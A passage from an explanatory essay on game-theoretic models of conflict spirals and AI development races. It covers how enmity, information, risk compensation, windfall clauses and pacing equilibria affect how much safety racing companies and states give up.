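
With *m* at 10 percent and *e* at 1 percent, this is 92 percent after one period, 69 percent after five and a little over 49 percent after twelve. That is just low enough to make a peaceful act worth the risk. If the other group is also peaceful and reads the act correctly, peace returns and lasts until the next mistake. If not, the conflict goes on for another twelve periods before anyone tries again.

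The table applies these formulas to two peaceful groups. Mistrust is 10 percent throughout, and a group loses 1 if it holds back when attacked. The last column gives the share of periods in which one group sees the other as hostile.

| Rate of misreading | Mistrust after one hostile-looking act | Periods between fresh attempts at peace | Share of time in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 2 | 14.5% |
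| 1% | 92% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 118 | 5.7% |

The share of time in conflict never falls below about 5.7 percent, no matter how rare misreadings become. If misreadings become ten times rarer, spirals start about a tenth as often, but each lasts about ten times as long.

Lowering mistrust helps much more. If *m* is 1 percent instead of 10, the floor drops to about 0.5 percent. If *m* is 40 percent, two peaceful groups spend 39 percent of their time in conflict even when they almost never misread each other.

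Overconfidence is especially harmful. Suppose the groups misread 10 percent of peaceful acts but believe they misread only 1 percent. They then wait twelve periods between attempts at peace, as they would if the rate really were 1 percent. They spend 46 percent of their time in conflict, about three times as much as if they knew the true rate.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that an international organisation that only helps countries read each other more accurately may achieve little, because conflicts become rarer but last longer. It also needs to reduce mistrust or let each country see when the other has misread it.

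A leader may also be able to break a spiral with an act that is hard to misread. One example is Nelson Mandela at the 1995 Rugby World Cup. He wore the jersey of South Africa's national team, when many people still associated the jersey with apartheid, and handed the trophy to the team's Afrikaner captain.

Accuracy helps more directly against a rival that is tempted to attack than against one that is frightened. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's deterrence game, the attacker wants to strike if it can avoid retaliation, and the defender wants to retaliate only against a real attack. With the defender's payoffs as before, the attacker strikes about 5 percent of the time if the defender misreads 10 percent of peaceful acts, and about 0.5 percent if the defender misreads 1 percent. In a cyberattack, the defender must also work out who was responsible. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive,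 the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more too.

The regular timetable in the 2014 model is artificial, since it requires every generation to know the date, but conflicts still end if nobody knows it. In that case, with *m* at 10 percent and *e* at 1 percent, a generation that sees hostility tries peace with a probability of about 8 percent, and peaceful groups spend about 11 percent of their time in conflict. Groups also keep trying peace if they remember several past acts, or a limited number of grievances from any time in the past.

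It is harder to show that real conflicts end for this reason. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902. After four calmer decades, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off unrest in Bogotá. The Conservatives took the unrest for a Liberal move against them, and the civil war known as La Violencia followed. A power-sharing agreement brought peace in 1957.

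Hardliners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the way to that agreement. The peace therefore did not depend on gentler leaders taking over, which fits the model. But the political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn also credits the two parties' "mutual horror and fear" at the violence, which could have made peace attractive whatever each side believed about the other's motives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that their mechanism still needs serious empirical testing.

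### Are tragic spirals rare?

In a 2005 book, Kydd used a one-shot model to argue that tragic spirals, in which peaceful states fight each other, are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. He reasoned that peaceful states usually recognise each other, so most conflicts involve at least one state that really is hostile.

The same result holds for a single encounter with the numbers used above. If 10 percent of actors are hostile and the rate of misreading is 10 percent, about 30 percent of all conflicts are between two peaceful actors. That share falls to 4 percent when the misreading rate is 1 percent, and to 0.4 percent when it is 0.1 percent.

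Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when groups meet repeatedly and forget how their conflicts began. In the example with forgetful generations, peaceful pairs still account for about a fifth of all conflict as the chance of misreading approaches zero. If a group that holds back against an attack loses 4 instead of 1, that share rises to about half.

In the milder case, the tragic share is a fifth, so Kydd's claim that it is a minority still holds. But better information no longer makes it disappear, the way he claimed it would. This brings the model closer to the view of Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, two theorists of international relations who thought that states seeking only safety would often end up in conflict.

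However, the reply depends heavily on forgetting. With full memory, a peaceful pair falls into a permanent trap only if the second mover misreads the first act. After one correct reading, that actor knows its rival is peaceful and will keep trying to restore peace. If misreading is rare, such traps are rare too, as Kydd predicted. So the dispute is partly about how well governments and peoples remember how their quarrels began. The historical examples favour Acemoglu and Wolitzky on this point, because the two sides so often disagree about who started it.

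## How enmity between racers lowers safety

The rivals described so far chose whether to attack. Racers instead choose how careful to be with a technology that could harm everyone if it goes wrong. They can cause a disaster without attacking each other if each would rather take that risk than see the other win.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the first formal model of how enmity between AI teams lowers safety. They assume that a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off among today's companies, which may lose customers to a less careful competitor if they delay a release for more testing.

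### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team in the model has a capability, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. Enmity is therefore the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win rather than let a rival win with a perfectly safe AI. At an enmity of 0.3, that risk is 30 percent.

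Some officials may have an enmity well above zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, as US defence secretary, saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore overtakes if

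*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead, Δ, is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 when enmity is 1, so the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. Its safety rises to 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and is complete when enmity is 0.2 or lower.

In this calculation, *e* is the second team's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but if enmities differed, lowering the leader's own would not make the leader any safer in this equilibrium. The leader can slow down only if the second team minds the leader's victory less.

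To find the overall risk, one averages 1 − Δ/*e* over all the leads that could occur. With *n* teams and *µ* at 1, the result is

risk = 1 − (1 − (1 − *e*)^(*n*+1)) / (*e*(*n* + 1)).

For two teams this simplifies to *e* − *e*²/3.

| Enmity | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two because the top two are usually closer together. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them.

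The percentages in the table are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity between real racers. They also depend on *µ*. When *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. Raising *µ* to 2 lowers the risk for two teams at full enmity from 67 to 42 percent, the same effect as halving enmity. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about *µ*, because it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

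Lower enmity reduces the risk even without an agreement. Each team in the table selfishly chooses its own level of safety, without promises, inspections or punishments, so neither has to trust the other. When enmity falls, the second team has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can take more precautions and still win. An agreement could reduce the risk further.

Concern for the rival works in the same way. Suppose enmity is 1, so the loser gets nothing, and each team gives its rival's payoff a weight *w*, as in the earlier games. A loser now gets *w* when the rival succeeds, so enmity is effectively 1 − *w*. Mild goodwill reduces the risk only slightly. With two teams, a weight of 0.1 cuts it from 67 to 63 percent, while a weight of 0.5 cuts it to 42 percent.

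### What racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more. They compared the case above with one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table gives the risk for two teams.

| *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
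|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Races are safest when teams don't know where they stand, because each team then has an even chance of winning without cutting safety. Cutting it would put those wins at risk. A team that knows it is weak would rarely win without cutting safety, so it has less to lose and takes more risk. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety decides who wins.

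But the table doesn't support secrecy in general. When *µ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities are safer if they reveal them.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A racer's odds of beating its rival are *e*^(*m*·lead), where *e* is the mathematical constant, *m* is how decisive the race is, and the lead is the difference in scores. With a lead of 0.1, a racer wins about 65 percent of the time when *m* is 6 and more than 99 percent of the time when *m* is 50.

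More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to bring victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, the ranking of the two switches when *m* is about 6. With public knowledge, racers may learn that they are far apart, which calms them, or close, which makes them reckless. When luck matters more, recklessness gains them less, and the calming effect outweighs it. Knowing no one's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

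They illustrate this with the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were spending heavily and keeping their work secret. This fits a race that had become more decisive, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so its enmity towards Germany had surely risen too.

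Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as an example of the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with their own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. The case shows that a country may race harder when it believes it is behind, but it provides little evidence about safety, because the figures are for missiles rather than neglected precautions.

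Knowing what a rival is doing is different from knowing how strong it is. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so no team can respond when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but if the news arrives too slowly, they may race until a disaster occurs.

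Even here, more transparency doesn't always help. When the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Hidden capabilities also make it harder to sustain pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can keep up with. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) discusses this problem.

### Laggards that gamble

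A racer that is behind can deploy what it has now or wait until it understands the technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model this choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a working paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

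Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity either makes a disaster more likely or makes no difference, provided that a shared disaster is still worse than losing. Most other factors that affect the risk in this model can either raise or lower it.

A race with a capable laggard can be more dangerous than a close race. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing anyway. Deploying halves its chance of losing to its rival, which raises its expected payoff by 0.5*e*, but the risk of disaster lowers that payoff by 0.2. It therefore deploys if *e* is above 0.4.

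If its chance of winning were only 5 percent, it would gamble only with an enmity above 0.8. A state that is hopelessly behind usually holds back. One that has caught up can often reach the same performance with a version it understands better, so when enmity is high the risk may fall as a capable laggard catches up. (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) looks for this behaviour in the laboratory.)

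Stafford and colleagues caution against treating this as a general reason for outsiders to help the laggard, or to help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity or to discourage both states from deploying the technology.

### When safety advances make racers bolder

Safety research can also make racers willing to deploy riskier systems, because people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Economists call this risk compensation.

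In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 22 percent risk of disaster each time, there is an equilibrium in which both states avoid it. With the paper's settings, the race then ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time. If researchers cut that risk to 16 percent per deployment, both states start using the most powerful version, and the race ends in disaster about 17 percent of the time.

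Further research does help after that, because the states are already deploying the most powerful version they have. At a 10 percent risk per deployment, the overall risk falls to about 11 percent. A safety advance is also more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile racers would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

A complete reversal like this is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model, which the group and Trager built into an interactive tool. It compares AI safety advances to seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Risk compensation usually reduces the benefits of these devices but doesn't eliminate them. In the model, a safety advance can raise the total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and the group considers this highly unlikely in practice. The group takes more seriously the possibility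 that competition could cancel the benefit of a safety advance.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds a smaller loss in a model of three AI companies. At the starting settings, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Producing a quarter more safety knowledge each month would lower the risk to 63 percent if the companies kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

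These figures depend on an assumed starting risk, but they make it hard to argue that safety research is generally useless in a race. It reduces risk by less than it would if the racers did not change their speed.

### Sharing the winnings

Racers can also reduce effective enmity, without liking each other any better, by agreeing in advance to share the winner's gains. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the benefits of AI, under which AI companies promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the 2013 race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

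Suppose the winner gives a share *τ* of its winnings to good causes. Let *q* be how bad a company finds it for the money to go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. At *q* = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at *q* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. A successful winner now gets 1 − *τq*. A loser gets less than that by only (1 − *τ*)*e*, because both benefit equally from the donated part. Dividing this gap by the winner's payoff gives the effective enmity:

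*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τq*).

The table applies this to two companies with public capabilities, an enmity of 1, *µ* at 1 and *q* at 0.4.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 49% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 15% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.60 |

When a race usually ends in disaster, each company does better by pledging everything, because a share in a safe outcome is worth more than a chance of winning. Bova and colleagues find that companies are most willing to pledge when the race is most dangerous. In a milder race, with *µ* at 2 and enmity at 0.5, companies gain from pledging everything only if *q* is about 0.4 or lower.

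Each company would prefer its rivals to sign a contract while it stays out. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. They checked whether companies would want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. Most would not, but a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe has nothing to gain from the clause.

Making the winner pay is a harder problem. A company that has just built an extremely powerful AI may be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce its promise to share the prize. If its rivals expect this, the clause won't reassure them beforehand. The model also assumes that companies can divide the prize. That is reasonable for profits, but a share of the money will do little to reassure a government that fears its rival's army.

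### One disaster, one winner, one enmity

The 2013 model is simple enough to solve by hand, but some of its simplifications make the race look safer than it would be. For example, it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, when in reality the loser may run dangerous tests too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' precautions count, which gives each side less reason to be careful because it gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. With two racers who know neither their own capability nor each other's, *µ* and enmity both at 1, and no luck involved, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

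The model also assumes that fear of disaster restrains each team, because a team that cuts its own safety makes disaster more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead puts the same catastrophic term in every player's payoff, so the term cancels out when a player decides whether to wait or deploy, and even an enormous disaster would not deter anyone. A racer that thinks its own actions won't affect whether disaster comes is closer to this second model. Persuading racers that AI is dangerous may therefore do little unless they also believe that their own precautions matter.

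The assumption that one team takes the whole prize probably errs in the other direction. In Gan's model, a company that loses the race keeps its other business unless a catastrophe occurs. At the starting settings, a loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55 percent of the time. If a head start mattered half as much, the risk of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 49 percent. So a race may be safer when customers can easily switch to a later product, however hostile the companies are to each other.

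Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity that a single fixed number would combine. Enmity can be high because the racers are already rivals. For example, the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to beat Britain to the atomic bomb than to beat Germany. Enmity can also be high because the technology would greatly shift the balance of power. Even bitter rivals have little reason to compromise safety for a slightly better fighter jet. Friendlier relations can reduce the enmity that comes from rivalry, but they may do less about the enmity that comes from a shift in power if each side worries about what a future government would do with that power.

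Enmity can also change during a race. Suppose a team thinks that a hostile rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and a peaceful rival's victory only a tenth as bad. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is hostile, its enmity is 0.19 on average. With two such teams, public capabilities and *µ* at 1, the risk of disaster is 18 percent. In the earlier example of misperception, one hostile-looking act raised mistrust from 10 to 53 percent. If each team misread the other in this way, without any change in either team's intentions, their enmity would rise to 0.57 and the risk of disaster to 46 percent.

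## When restraint is in each racer's own interest

The teams in the 2013 race model could choose how much care to take, but not whether to race. Real companies and governments can also slow down or stop. Whether a selfish one would do so depends largely on what it would want to do if its rival had stopped. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if it would press on and win, and a stag hunt if it would rather stop too.

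### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will give a decisive economic and military advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". In his view, governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent, and a treaty would be unstable because a country could quickly break out of it and reach superintelligence first.

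Hunter Ash, also quoted in the post, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so it can strike back if attacked, and this deters attackers. But if building a superintelligence amounts to using it, a country that has kept its promise not to build one has nothing to strike back with. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

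In the RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this reasoning holds. In their model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each country loses *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

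Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20 percent. The gain from accelerating is then 2.4, so everything depends on whether the two countries put the cost of the added risk above or below 2.4. Despite its title, the RAND report doesn't say which it is.

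Once the other country has accelerated, *c* drops out of the decision, as the shared catastrophe does in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan notes that the RAND countries choose before the race begins, while the players in his own model assume the rival is already racing. In both models, racing is the best response to a rival that races. The models differ on whether the rival might still stop, and that can't be settled with algebra.

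### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the argument for racing to superintelligence but conclude that racing is against each state's own interest. If a superintelligence could overpower any army, losing control of it would endanger the state that built it as much as anyone else. To secure a lasting lead, the system would also have to improve too fast for any rival to catch up, which would leave its builders little time to learn how to control it. A rival that saw such a system coming might bomb the data centres before it was finished. If the United States did win, the few people in charge of the system would have the means to carry out a coup, so victory might destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect.

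So the assumption that raises the value of winning also makes disaster worse and more likely. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would hold back if it believed the other would. They argue persuasively that building is dangerous, but the same assumption also makes a rival's victory harder to accept. A state that doubts its rival will hold back therefore has more reason to race, even if it would prefer a joint pause.

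Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that when one side races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. The usual payoff table leaves out this effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed.

The heads of AI companies sometimes talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and take it to mean that each company would slow down if its rivals did. But the answers would also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides still prefer a joint pause to a joint race. It would have been more revealing to ask whether they would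 keep going if every competitor had already stopped.

### Where one game turns into the other

The LessWrong post gives a simple way to find the dividing line. Let *W* be what a side gains by winning with a safe AI, *D* what it loses in a disaster, and *q* the chance that whoever builds the AI causes a disaster. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds while its rival pauses can expect

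(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

Pausing as well gives 0, so building stops paying once *qD* is larger than (1 − *q*)*W*. This happens when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The crossover is at 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if the two are equal. Ash's figure of well over 50 percent therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the benefit of winning would be greater than the harm of disaster.

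Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, and the post concludes that, by the company leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. This conclusion depends on *W*, which is hard to estimate. One commenter pointed out that *W* could exceed *D* for someone who wants to fill the universe with their own values. The commenter added that an individual leader might hope a superintelligence would come in time to save them from dying of old age. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers aren't counting on that, though the heads of AI companies might be.

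The formula doesn't include *L*, what a side loses if its rival wins safely. If the rival has paused, it isn't going to win, so fear of losing gives the other side no reason to build and therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

### How sure each side must be

Fear of losing does make a stag hunt harder to play, because nobody can be certain that the rival will pause. If the rival builds, joining in gives a side an even chance of winning, which is worth (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 more to it than pausing. If the rival pauses, pausing too is better by *qD* − (1 − *q*)*W*. A selfish side should therefore pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is at least

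(1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*) / (2*qD* + (1 − *q*)(*L* − *W*)).

The table gives this minimum when disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed if *L* = *W* | Confidence needed if *L* = 4*W* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% | 67% |
| 30% | 26% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 24% |

A leader who puts the risk at 10 percent is exactly at the crossover here, where no realistic amount of trust would be enough to justify pausing. At 30 percent, even a fairly doubtful leader should pause.

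Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect, because a joint pause is so much better than racing. This is right when disaster is likely, but one of their own examples shows how much confidence a pause can require. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China wouldn't build one.

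They think inspectors could reach that kind of confidence, since a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are easy to observe. They concede this would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power.

All of this assumes that a second racer adds no risk. Suppose that a rival building alone would cause a disaster 20 percent of the time, and that a second side joining in would start a rushed contest. If *L* equals *W* and *D* is nine times *W*, a selfish side does better to stay out if the contest would raise the risk above 29 percent, even though its rival is still building. Close rivals cut safety in the models of the last section, so the risk could easily rise that far.

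### Disagreement and hostility

The two sides may disagree about *q*. Suppose *D* is again nine times *W*, and one country thinks the risk is 5 percent while the other thinks it is 20. The first is below the crossover, so it builds whatever the second does. The second would pause if the first did too, but it can see that the first won't, so it also builds. Raising the second country's estimate of the risk would not help unless the estimate rose high enough for it to stay out alone. Abraham and colleagues accordingly make cooperation depend on a shared assessment of the risks, and they list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out.

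Each side may also think that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls the resulting incentive to win the race the "saviour premium". It equals *D* times the difference in risk, so it grows with the severity of the disaster. If a side estimates its own risk at 20 percent and its rival's at 40, with *L* equal to *W*, the premium raises the confidence it needs before pausing from 44 to 62 percent. If both sides believe their own AI is safer, at least one is wrong, but both need more confidence before pausing.

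Hostility can raise either *W* or *L*, with different effects. A state that dreads defeat has a high *L*. It needs more assurance but will still pause if it trusts its rival to do the same. A state that wants to dominate its rival has a high *W*, which raises the crossover. If *W* doubles while *D* stays the same, the crossover rises from 10 to 18 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, such a state would build even if it were certain its rival had stopped. Reassurance can therefore persuade the frightened state to pause but not the ambitious one, much as the spiral and deterrence models would suggest.

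Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, represent hostility as a "winner's advantage" between 0 and 1. (Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.) In their model, a state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first, and would do so safely. A state that races is more likely to win but runs a 15 percent risk of disaster. When the two states are equal and technological uncertainty is set to the model's low level, a joint pause is stable at the maximum winner's advantage only if disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At a winner's advantage of 0.7, disaster needs to be only 0.8 times as bad.

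When two states are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, the winner's advantage is at its maximum, and disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever the other does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning. If the states were equal and feared disaster just as much, both could pause.

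### Two companies that can change speed

So far each side has chosen once and for all. Abraham and colleagues also let their countries collect returns in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating against a baseline rival would bring a country a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives. The country will still keep to the baseline if steady development yields enough extra in the rounds before then. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, steady development needs to yield only 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to yield 1 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

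Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* appeared in September 2026, the month Amodei called for pacing. It models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Each company cares only about its own profits. It chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds.

A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a company can advance. While the more capable company is at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. As the gap between capability and the threshold widens, the rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, usually rises and never falls.

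Until then, a company's profits grow at a rate of *α* times its own speed minus *β* times its rival's speed. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both companies' profits grow if they advance at the same speed.

Suppose both companies start at the safety threshold. If they race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*. If they pace, moving with the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk. Let *λ* be the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing hazard does. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the growth that pacing gives up. Below that cutoff, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so they can't sustain pacing.

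A company that is ahead can gain by slowing down even if its rival never does. If it slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, and its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits, but it is safe until the rival catches up. When *λ* is above a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, the safety is worth more than the growth, so the leader slows down. Racing at all times is then no longer an equilibrium.

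| Effective hazard | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | below 0.5 | only racing |
| (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) ≤ *λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α* | 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
| *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α* | above 1 | only pacing |

The middle band is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it exists only because each company's progress hurts the other. If *β* were 0, the two cutoffs would coincide and the hazard alone would determine whether restraint is in each company's interest.

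Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle band, with *λ* at 0.9 and profits discounted at a rate of 3. Per unit of current profit, pacing is worth 0.400 to each company and racing 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But if a company with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, the company that slowed down gets 0.340, less than if it had raced from the start.

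In the pacing equilibrium, a company that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if the lead and the danger are not too great. If the two are level with each other and slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety has caught up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because a pause long enough to reach safety would give up too much growth and still leave them exposed to disaster in the meantime. Companies that would have paced from a safer starting point can therefore end up racing if they wait too long.

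Faster safety progress, greater hazards and more patience all favour pacing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing remains. If *g* falls to 0.05, the cutoffs rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and only racing remains. Safety research made racers bolder in some of the last section's models, but here it makes them more willing to slow down, because the safe speed is higher.

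No one has measured these quantities for real companies, and the model assumes that both companies know the hazard and agree on the threshold. If one of them thought the hazard was 0.4, it would race, and its rival would have to respond. On the other hand, the companies in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Companies that cared about that harm would pace more readily.

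### Capabilities the rival can't see

A company can punish a rival for speeding up only after noticing the speedup. AI companies often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it. They assume that the rival sees the model only once it is deployed, which is also when its profits and risks begin.

A company that breaks a joint pace can now race unnoticed for the length of the lag, *T*. When its new models come out, the rival starts racing too, but remains (1 − *g*)*T* behind. The cheating company keeps that lead, and the extra profits it brings, until there is a disaster. A longer lag produces a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

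With *α* at 2, *β* at 1, *g* at 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formula gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | pacing can't hold |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

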